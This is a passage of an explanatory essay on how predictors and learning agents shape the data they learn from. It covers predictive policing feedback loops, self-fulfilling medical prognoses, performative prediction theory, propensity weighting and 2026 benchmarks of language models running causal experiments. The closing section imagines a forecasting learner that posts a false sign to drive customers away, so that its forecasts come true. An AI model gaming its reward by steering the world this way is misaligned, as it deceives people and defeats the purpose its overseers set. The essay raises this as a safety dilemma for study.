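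| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons only | 49% |
| Records and lessons | 49% |
| Records only | 54% |
| Records, with temporary advice for each task | 60% |

Agents that kept lessons alongside the records did worse on average than agents that kept only the records. This is better evidence for discarding lessons than for the explanation that errors in old lessons are reproduced in new ones. The direct evidence for that explanation is that later lessons resembled earlier ones, which could also happen if a model independently made the same mistake twice. Even advice that is discarded after one run affects that run, and the agent keeps the run's record. If the agent avoids the same tool in every record, new advice written from those records will be based on no more evidence about that tool than the old lesson was.

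## Deployed predictors that change what they predict

Many prediction systems only give a map or a risk score to police officers, doctors or teachers, who decide what to do with it. If these people follow the predictions, the system still influences the data that its developers later use to check and retrain it.

### Patrols and the crimes they discover

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can send patrols there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, so the forecasts influence which crimes enter the records.

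Their model is an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two districts have equal crime, half of all patrols discover an incident, and the records start with six incidents in A and four in B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the department updates its records only once, after 100 days.

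| | District A | District B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Patrols over 100 days | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Incidents discovered | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| All records afterwards | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| All records afterwards, with a correction | 18 | 16 | 53% |

Without the correction, the department has six times as many records as before, and they still show 50 per cent more crime in A. In the urn itself, which changes daily, the shares vary randomly at first and then settle. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. With six balls for A and four for B, A ends up with 60 per cent of the patrols on average, but in about one run in four most of them go to B. However long the patrols continue, the department never learns from its records that the districts are equal.

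The correction is to discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of the patrols. The department keeps 40 per cent of A's 30 incidents and 60 per cent of B's 20, which makes 12 each. If $p$ is A's share of the patrols, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the chances of discovering a crime on a patrol, new records arrive in the ratios

$$\underbrace{p\,\lambda_A : (1-p)\,\lambda_B}_{\text{without the correction}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{p(1-p)\,\lambda_A : (1-p)p\,\lambda_B = \lambda_A : \lambda_B}_{\text{with the correction}}$$

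This works only while both districts get some patrols.

If one district has more crime, the uncorrected urn eventually sends it every patrol, even if the chance of discovering a crime is 10 per cent in the first district and 11 per cent in the second. But on the average path, the second district's records grow only in proportion to the 1.1th power of the first's. Starting from ten records each, the second district would need almost nine billion years of daily patrols to reach a 90 per cent share. When crime rates are this similar, the department is much more likely to preserve its initial bias than to end up sending every patrol to one district. The shift is faster if the rates differ more, or if the software discards old incidents so that each new one counts for more.

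Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and removed 1 per cent of the balls each day. They compared the district that had the most recorded incidents to two others. The last column below comes from their formula for a department that gives equal weight to discovered and reported incidents.

| Compared with | Share of patrols that would match drug use | Share if only discoveries count | Share if reports count too |
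|---|---|---|---|
| The district with the second most records | 57% | 100% | 60% |
| A randomly chosen district | 61% | 100% | 66% |

Reports from residents remove most of the distortion, at least if people report crime equally often everywhere, as the model assumes. But when the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial program that treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks, its allocations varied wildly between runs and remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

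### Simulated patrols and real ones

The Oakland data came from a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who fed police records of drug crime into PredPol's published algorithm. They estimated that people across the city were about equally likely to use drugs, but two areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest, according to the American Mathematical Society. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols find extra crime, the algorithm's predictions moved further from the estimated drug use.

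The Markup (2021) points out that this study did not use PredPol's actual predictions and that no officer patrolled based on its results. PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. So the simulation shows what the algorithm can do with records that depend heavily on where police look, and it may behave quite differently with burglaries that victims report.

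The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, chosen at random to be either the algorithm's or a human analyst's. The algorithm made its predictions from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests, and no increase in total arrests on the algorithm's days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled, but arrests per crime there stayed the same or fell.

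The Markup describes this as research by PredPol's founders, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several of the original trial report's authors had a financial stake in the company. The trial's design also makes it a poor test of feedback. The two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any lasting effect on the records would have affected both. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes would also hide a feedback loop if the patrols increased the number of recorded crimes.

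A 2013 pilot program in Chicago gives some evidence of feedback. The police listed the people they considered most at risk of gun violence, so that commanders could offer them help. *Predictions put into practice* found that people on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting, and suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, the predictions influenced the arrest records. A complete feedback loop would also require those arrests to raise later risk scores.

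More recent work on the policing loop still relies on simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore in eight settings, each with a different combination of assumptions. It compared PredPol's method with two versions of an older one, mapping where past crimes were densest. All three produced feedback loops. On average over the 300 days, PredPol's method detected the most crime in seven settings and divided officers most equally between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings the loop sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, so which neighbourhoods get more officers depends on the city's data.

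### Patients who do not get the treatment

Medical predictions can change what happens to patients as well as what enters the records. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and gives radiotherapy only to patients predicted to survive that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

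Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours, and used to treat all such patients. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without. A model trained on the old records correctly learns survival rates of 60 and 40 per cent. If the hospital then treats only patients with a predicted rate above 50 per cent, those with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and 20 more of them die within six months.

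A common measure of a model's accuracy is the *AUC*, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who survived above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. With only two groups of patients, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors with the better prediction and the share of deaths with the worse one. At this hospital,

$$\text{AUC before} = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{60}{100} + \tfrac{60}{100}\right) = 0.60, \qquad \text{AUC after} = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{60}{80} + \tfrac{80}{120}\right) = 0.71.$$

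The model looks better after deployment because the group with the worse prediction now does even worse.

The theorem in the paper covers hospitals that previously treated everyone or no one, and then start treating only patients whose predicted chance of some outcome is above a threshold. The model uses one feature with two values, which splits patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment doesn't make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment. The change is harmful if it takes away a treatment that helped a group, or introduces one that hurts it. Both conditions hold in the radiotherapy example.

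A useful model can look worse after deployment. For example, a clinic might start giving a preventive drug to patients whom a model predicts to be at high risk of a heart attack. Before the drug, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients had heart attacks. The drug reduces the 30 to 15, and the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A clinic that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it, even though it had helped prevent 15 heart attacks.

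A loss of *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a better warning sign. The radiotherapy model predicts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20 per cent of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment had no effect. But a mismatch does not show whether the change did good or harm, since the preventive drug would cause one too. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 20 per cent, the mismatch will disappear and the hospital will continue to withhold the treatment.

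*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A hospital offers a machine that adds oxygen to the blood only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, so they don't get the machine and they die. The retrained model then predicts that such patients have no chance, and the hospital would not notice if the machines improved enough to save them.

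Both examples are hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues' further calculations use simulated patients. The closest real evidence concerns doctors' predictions. The 2026 review *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* describes concerns that doctors stop life support too soon after severe brain injuries and so make a pessimistic prognosis come true. In one study it cites, 14.5 per cent of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on a coma scale had a good outcome six months later. So even the lowest score does not rule out recovery, but this figure does not show how many patients died because of a mistaken prognosis.

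### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

A model can also learn a false explanation from decisions that people made before it existed. Caruana (2017) describes a program that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often, but they tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. The program did not learn that their low death rate depended on this treatment.

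Caruana's team noticed the problem because this program learned readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same pattern, and using it to decide whom to admit could have hurt people with asthma. Collecting correct data would have been unethical, since it would presumably have meant withholding care from these patients.

This error would behave differently from the radiotherapy model's after deployment. Suppose that 8 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20 per cent without it, and that a hospital reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 15 per cent. The model predicts 8 per cent, so patients with asthma lose intensive care and 20 per cent die. Comparing predictions with results would reveal the error. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records alone, the model predicts 20 per cent,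 the patients get intensive care again, and their death rate falls back to 8 per cent. The next retraining repeats the original mistake. The hospital therefore keeps alternating between giving and withholding intensive care, like the seller who kept switching between two prices, whereas the radiotherapy hospital settles after one retraining.

### Stable models and best models

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, together with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, developed a general theory of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes it predicts. Let $\theta$ stand for a model and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people use it. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $z$, its *performative risk* is its average error on the data it produces,

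$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model $\theta_{PS}$ has the lowest error of all models on the data that $\theta_{PS}$ produces, so retraining on that data doesn't change it. Performative stability is close to the belief condition in a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a simplified bank with two equally large groups of borrowers, risky and safe. If the bank predicted a default rate of 50 per cent for both, 70 per cent of risky borrowers and 30 per cent of safe ones would default. But the bank charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Each percentage point it adds to its prediction for risky borrowers raises their default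 rate by a quarter of a point. Lowering its prediction for safe borrowers reduces their default rate by the same ratio.

| Model | Predicted default rate, risky borrowers | Actual default rate, risky borrowers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| After one retraining | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| After two | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
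| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model overstates the risk by ten percentage points. It still has the lowest error because its extreme predictions make defaults easier to predict, so choosing models by accuracy alone can favour those that steer outcomes. Retraining doesn't find this model because each round treats the latest data as if the previous model had not influenced them. The model is optimal only in its prediction error, and the extra interest doesn't help the risky borrowers.

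Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The number $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error function, so a large $\gamma$ means that error rises steeply away from the best model. The number $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the error function changes when the data or the model change. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks every round if this factor is below one. At the bank, each retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to a quarter of what it was.

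The proof also requires the model's effect on the data to be smooth. The effect is not smooth at the pneumonia hospital, because a small change in predicted risk around 15 per cent changes the treatment completely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. Retraining may still converge, as it does at the radiotherapy hospital.

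Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model, even when retraining reliably converges to it.

### Accurate models with false explanations

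The retrained radiotherapy model is both stable and optimal. It correctly predicts survival rates of 60 and 20 per cent, and its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 when the hospital treated everyone. No model that uses tumour growth has a lower error under the hospital's rule. The hospital would still be wrong to explain the 20 per cent survival rate by saying that patients with fast-growing tumours are beyond help.

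As with the kiosk that never opens in the evening, the new records can't show this, because they contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. The old records contain a clue, because 40 per cent of these patients used to survive. But something else might have changed at the same time, such as another treatment or the kind of patients the hospital saw. And a hospital that retrains only on recent data doesn't use the old records.

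Even a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret if nobody records what people did with the predictions. Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin gave schools scores for how likely each pupil in grades 6 to 9 was to graduate on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically collected data on what they did. If a pupil with a low score graduated, the score might have been wrong, or it might have led a teacher to help. A pupil who dropped out might have done so anyway, or might have done so because the low score led the school to give up on them.

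## What a learner needs to discover its own influence

To discover its own influence, a learner needs both variation in its actions and a record of them. The radiotherapy hospital recorded its treatments but never varied them among patients with the same kind of tumour. Wisconsin's schools may have varied their responses to the graduation scores, but the state kept no systematic record of those responses.

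### Exploration without a log

The original kiosk learner has closed its evenings for good and does not record whether it was open. Suppose it now opens on a random 5 per cent of evenings, as ε-greedy exploration would make it do with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The camera then counts a customer on

$$0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.23$$

of evenings. The learner's estimate creeps up from 0.20 to 0.23, and it stays closed on the other 95 per cent of evenings. If it opened on a share $e$ of evenings, the camera would count a customer on $0.2 + 0.6e$ of them, which exceeds one half only if $e$ does. Since ε-greedy exploration never takes the worse-looking action more than half the time, no value of $\varepsilon$ would reliably change the learner's mind.

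The learner expects to lose 0.54 on each exploratory evening, but it earns 0.6 on average. The accounts could replace the missing log, because the day's result is 1 or −1 if the kiosk opened in the evening and 0 if it didn't. But a model that only predicts arrivals from the time of day doesn't use the accounts.

A log without exploration is no better. The learner that recorded whether it was open, but never opened again, kept an estimate of 0.50 for open evenings however long it waited. With both a log and 5 per cent exploration, 1,000 evenings would typically look like this:

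| Evenings | Number | With a customer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Closed | 950 | 190 | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 230 | 0.23 |

The learner without a log sees only the last row. For the learner with a log, the rate on open evenings is 0.80, with a typical chance error of about 0.06, so it is clearly above one half.

### Weighting by propensity

The comparison is fair because the learner chose its open evenings at random. If it is more likely to open on some evenings than on others, it can correct for this using the *propensity*, the probability with which it took a given action in a given situation. Let $y_t$ be 1 if a customer came on evening $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the probability with which the learner opened that evening. An estimate of the arrival rate if the kiosk opened every evening is then

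$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t\,:\,\text{open}} \frac{y_t}{p_t}.$$

With a propensity of 0.05, each customer on an open evening counts as 20, which gives $40 \times 20 / 1{,}000 = 0.8$. Dividing 40 by 50 gives the same answer, but this shortcut fails when the propensity varies.

Suppose there is a concert on one evening in five. As before, an open kiosk gets a customer with probability 0.9 on concert evenings and 0.6 on others, or 0.66 on average. The learner opens on half of the concert evenings and 5 per cent of the rest. Over 1,000 evenings, it can expect 90 customers from 100 openings on concert evenings and 24 from 40 openings on other evenings. The simple average is $114/140 = 0.81$, which is too high. Weighting gives

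$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\left(\frac{90}{0.5} + \frac{24}{0.05}\right) = 0.66.$$

The learner doesn't need a record of the concerts for this calculation, as long as it saved the propensity each evening. If a previous owner chose the evenings by unrecorded judgement, the learner has no propensity to divide by.

The estimate becomes very noisy when exploration is rare. The table returns to the kiosk without concerts, where the true rate is 0.8.

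| Chance of opening each evening | Expected openings in 1,000 evenings | Typical error of the weighted estimate | Typical error of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.89 | often no openings |

The weighted estimate is noisier partly because the number of openings varies. If the learner opens 65 times instead of 50 and gets 52 customers, the formula gives 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. Dividing by the total weight of the openings, $65 \times 20 = 1{,}300$, instead of by 1,000 brings the estimate back to 0.8. But if the learner opens with a probability of one in a thousand, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never opens, and no formula can make up for the missing data.

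### When trying an action is dangerous

A learner that believes the evening rate is 0.2 expects to lose 0.6 each time it opens, or 30 over 50 exploratory openings. The kiosk can survive that loss even if the belief is true. A hospital may not be able to justify an equivalent experiment. In the pneumonia example, 8 per cent of patients with asthma died with intensive care and 20 per cent without it. If the hospital withheld intensive care from 50 randomly chosen patients with asthma to measure its effect, about six more of them would die. The estimate of the death rate without intensive care would still have a typical error of nearly six percentage points.

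Some actions also end the experiment. An agent that takes an irreversible action with probability 0.05 at every step has a 99.4 per cent chance of taking it within 100 steps. If the action destroys the agent, the agent can't collect any more data. A designer can forbid such actions, but then the agent can't test its beliefs about them.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a certain treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions there to see what happens. To treat these patients well from the first day, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. Someone must have acquired this knowledge earlier, perhaps through experiments on willing volunteers.

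### How animals discount their own movements

Animals have to separate their own influence from outside events whenever they move. When a fly turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes much as it would if the surroundings had turned. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes early experiments in which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt placed flies inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder rotated, a fly turned its body to compensate. When the fly turned by itself in a still cylinder, it did not compensate, although the stripes crossed its eyes in the same way.

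The usual explanation is that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, called an *efference copy*. An internal model uses this copy to predict what the animal will sense from its movement, and the animal attributes any difference between prediction and sensation to the outside world. The copy works like the kiosk's log of its actions.

The experimenters then turned the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. When the fly next moved by itself, it began to spin. Suppose a turn normally shifts the stripes 10 degrees to the right. The fly's model predicts a shift of +10, the eyes register +10, and the difference is zero. With the eyes swapped, they register −10, so the difference is −20 and the fly reacts as if the world were rotating.

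This mechanism is incomplete in people. The world seems to move when someone gently presses on one of their eyes with a finger, but not when their eye muscles move the eye. The person controls the finger as much as the eye muscles, but the brain treats the motion the finger causes as external. The kiosk's learner makes much the same mistake about its shutters.

An efference copy does not explain how an animal learns what to predict, because it only ever senses its own effects and outside events mixed together. Wilkins and Stathis propose that an artificial agent use doing nothing as its baseline. If $x$ is what the agent observes now and $X'$ is what it observes next, the effect of action $a$ is

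$$E[X'(a) \mid x] - E[X'(\varnothing) \mid x],$$

where $\varnothing$ is the *null action*, such as leaving the controls of a video game alone. A neural network learns to predict how the observation will change after each action, including the null action. The predicted change after doing nothing is the external part, and the rest is the agent's own effect. At the kiosk, staying closed is the natural null action. The external part of the evening arrival rate is 0.2, and opening adds 0.6.

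Wilkins and Stathis tested this in three simulated environments. In the first, an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the network correctly treated gravity as external. They contrast this with an earlier walking robot, whose internal model was learned on flat ground and included gravity among the effects of the robot's movements, so the robot would lose its balance on Mars. In the second, a chicken crossed a road, and the network separated the chicken's movement from the traffic. In the third, an agent stood on a platform that turned at random. The network could tell the agent's turns from the platform's even when the two cancelled out, although the platform's colour indicated which way the platform would turn next.

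The method assumes that the agent chooses its actions based only on what it currently observes, and that outside events unfold in the same way whichever action it takes. The agent also needs experience of doing nothing in situations like the present one. An agent that has always opened in the morning and always closed in the evening lacks this experience, so it still has to vary its actions.

### Whether scale is enough

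A large language model has read about far more experiments than a kiosk could ever run, so a sufficiently capable model might not need to explore. Some AI safety researchers doubted this when language models still learned almost entirely from fixed collections of text. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers train a large model to predict a fixed dataset, and such a model uses any correlation that reduces its average error.
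2. The dataset omits some of the causes behind it, such as what the writers of a text knew.
3. More data, even from more varied sources, doesn't make up for the omission.
4. Developers then use the model to act, and its actions change the correlations it relies on.

They concluded that larger models would still confuse causes with mere correlates and would fail when they acted.

The kiosk with concerts illustrates the third premise, which is the least obvious. Suppose a model learns from the logs of many kiosks. Half of the recorded openings come from owners who opened only on concert evenings and half from owners who opened every evening. The logs don't include concerts or the owners' identities. Open kiosks had a customer 90 per cent of the time for the first kind of owner and 66 per cent for the second, so the model learns a rate of 78 per cent, which is wrong for both. More records of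 the same kind would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to either correct rate.

One reply is that a large model can infer what the dataset omits. The style of a text often reveals which website it came from, and a kiosk's long history might reveal that its owner opens only one evening in five. Defenders of the argument answer that a model without labels or interventions can guess at a hidden variable but can't confirm the guess. Whether it can confirm the guess depends on the data. The kiosk owner's opening pattern would give a model strong evidence, but the log of opened boxes contains no evidence of what the expert knew.

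Another reply is that the text contains explanations of causes. A model has to learn something about causation to predict textbooks, clinical trials and arguments about confounding. Most people also learn science from reading rather than from their own experiments. The defenders respond that general principles don't supply the missing facts of a particular case. At the kiosk, though, a model that has read about shops would already infer that closed shutters probably put customers off. Such knowledge should help less with an unfamiliar machine or a new drug.

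Some critics also expect false patterns to disappear as models improve, because one true cause can replace many shallow correlations and predict better. This might happen when the false rule sometimes predicts wrongly. A better model wouldn't help in the box problem, because the belief that a prize is certain fits every entry in the log.

The most practical objection is that developers can train a model further on its own actions, so that it fails at first and then learns. The defenders worry that it will only replace old spurious correlations with new ones that fit the new data. This happened to the maze agents, but the language model improved, becoming less biased toward frequently pressed buttons. Many models are now trained on their own actions, so the first premise describes current models less well than those of a few years ago. *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress*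 argues that developers were probably still scaling the wrong kind of prediction. A model that interacts with the world needs to predict the consequences of its actions, $P(X \mid do(A))$, not just the contents of a static dataset.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

A fixed dataset can also contain experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert, then let them act in new situations. Each situation had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, and was then told to maximise one of them.

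D never influenced E in the training data, but it strongly influenced E in the tests, and in the hardest ones it was the best variable to change. The agents discovered this link through their own experiments and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Their choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. In another test, with ten variables, the agents correctly experimented on combinations of variables that the expert had never tested together in the training data.

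These agents avoided self-delusion because the expert had no private information. Unlike the expert in the box problem, this one learned everything it knew about the causal links from experiments that were also in the record. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a scientist's experimental data are still interventional when someone else reads about them, and that internet text contains many descriptions of interventions and their results.

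Another experiment also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. The model had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the answer in each was one of the same two features. Chinchilla could also find the answer when it was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

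In the five-variable experiment, the agents experimented in a separate phase before they had a goal, so experimenting didn't interfere with pursuing it. The kiosk has no such phase, because every night it opens as an experiment is also a night of trading. Lampinen and colleagues caution that confounding remains a problem for passive learners, and they expect agents that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies.

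### What a capable agent must know

Two theorems show what an agent must have learned if it already performs well. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes good decisions even after changes to its environment. They measure its *regret*, which is how much less reward it gets than the best possible policy would. They prove that if the regret is small for a large enough set of changes, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. If the regret is zero, the reconstructed model is exact.

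The street cleaner who works near the kiosk illustrates the reconstruction. Suppose sweeping gains 1 if the pavement is empty and loses 1 if a customer is in the way, so the cleaner sweeps if the chance of a customer is below one half. Someone announces that, with probability $q$, they will send a customer to the closed kiosk that evening whatever happens. If the cleaner estimates the usual evening rate at 0.2, the chance of a customer becomes $q + (1-q) \times 0.2$, which reaches one half at $q = 0.375$. An observer who sees the cleaner stop sweeping at exactly that value can therefore infer the estimate of 0.2.

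Suppose next that someone forces the kiosk to open and tells the cleaner. The cleaner will do badly unless they know that opening brings customers. A cleaner who does well after every such change must therefore know this, which the kiosk's own learner does not.

The theorem covers the cleaner, because sweeping doesn't affect arrivals, but not the kiosk's learner, whose decisions do affect them. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends it to some sequential decisions in which actions affect the environment.

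Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow the agent to influence its environment from the start. Their agent stays in one environment but can achieve many different goals, each made up of several steps. They prove that its policy contains an approximate *world model*, meaning the probability $P$ of each next state after each action. If the agent's success rate on goals of up to $n$ steps is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in each probability is at most

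$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an open kiosk gets a customer with probability 0.8 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error in estimating that probability is at most 0.19 when the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.06 when it can handle 101. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals, and its choice shows which one is more achievable. At the kiosk, one goal might be to get more than $k$ customers in the next 100 openings, and the other to get $k$ or fewer. As $k$ rises, an agent that chose well would switch from the first goal to the second at about 80.

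| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can handle | all simple changes to the environment's variables, when told of them | many multi-step goals in one environment |
| Do its actions influence the environment? | no | yes |
| Main conditions on the environment | the best decision depends on its probabilities | finite, unchanging and fully observed, with every state reachable from every other |
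| What its policy must contain | an approximate causal model | approximate probabilities of what follows each action |

The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible actions, the most dangerous ones to explore. The theorem also gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

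Neither theorem implies that training on self-generated data will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. The records of a kiosk that never opens in the evening, for example, don't determine one. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agents learned from data in which a random policy chose the actions, so they didn't have to explore for themselves.

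### Do language models run the right experiments?

Several tests from 2026 examine whether language models choose informative actions. In all three below, the model is told that it can intervene and which variables it can set. It therefore doesn't have to suspect that its own routine may have produced the pattern in the data, which is the step the kiosk's learner misses.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested how well models could work out a network of causal links using a limited number of interventions. The score combined the share of true links a method found with the share of its claimed links that were right. A conventional statistical method with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7, GPT-5.4 scored 22.9, and randomly drawn networks scored 23.6. Deb and colleagues describe these results as a check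 on the benchmark, which they plan to recalibrate because random guessing does so well.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on a similar task, with meaningless variable names so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read. The models had to find out which variables affect an outcome directly. The most reliable way to do this is a controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed. In 15 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw the full causal network and only had to estimate the size of each effect, but it ran no controlled experiments.

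The same model did much better when the researchers supplied the results of controlled experiments, identifying the direct causes in 14 of 15 tasks. It identified them in only 9 of 15 when the supplied experiments let the other variables respond. Those experiments measure total effects, so the model was making the kiosk learner's mistake of treating a total effect as a direct one.

Across all the models, Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5 per cent of errors to poor experiments rather than poor reasoning about the results. Their method inflates this figure somewhat, because an agent that never collects adequate evidence has no chance to misread it. In one comparison, a budget 125 times larger raised the success rate from 17 to 78 per cent, but even then the agents mostly just tried more things, and ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of attempts. Three models that never ran controlled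 experiments unprompted did run them when given a written five-step procedure, though they still did worse than stronger models.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to practical work. The output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other system has fallen, and the model has 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. The existing records are misleading, so a fix based on correlations in them usually fails. To pass, the model must recover at least 90 per cent of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent.

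Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4 per cent, although it answered 96 per cent of a separate set of questions correctly when told which comparison to make. In some of the simulated systems, the records suggested moving a control in the wrong direction, much as the kiosk's records suggest staying closed. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 56 per cent of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38 per cent. When a system had two independent faults, no model found a fix more than 6 per cent of the time.

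Chen and colleagues also traced where each investigation went wrong. Most of the models with downloadable weights failed, in more than half of the cases, to individually test any control that acted on the real cause. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. When a model tried a fix that worked, it almost always recommended that fix.

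## The risk of a learner that knows its influence

A learner that discovers its own influence can also use it. Suppose the kiosk's owner rewards the learner for accurate forecasts of arrivals instead of for profit. A learner that ignores the shutters will keep believing that evenings are quiet. One that understands how people respond to the kiosk could hang up a sign saying the kiosk has moved, forecast no customers, and be right every evening. Its causal beliefs would be correct, but it would have driven away the customers it was supposed to forecast.

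People who work on AI safety face a dilemma. A learner seems to need a model of its own effects to correct a false explanation, but a learner with such a model can then also score well by making the world easier to predict.

### Agents outside and inside their world

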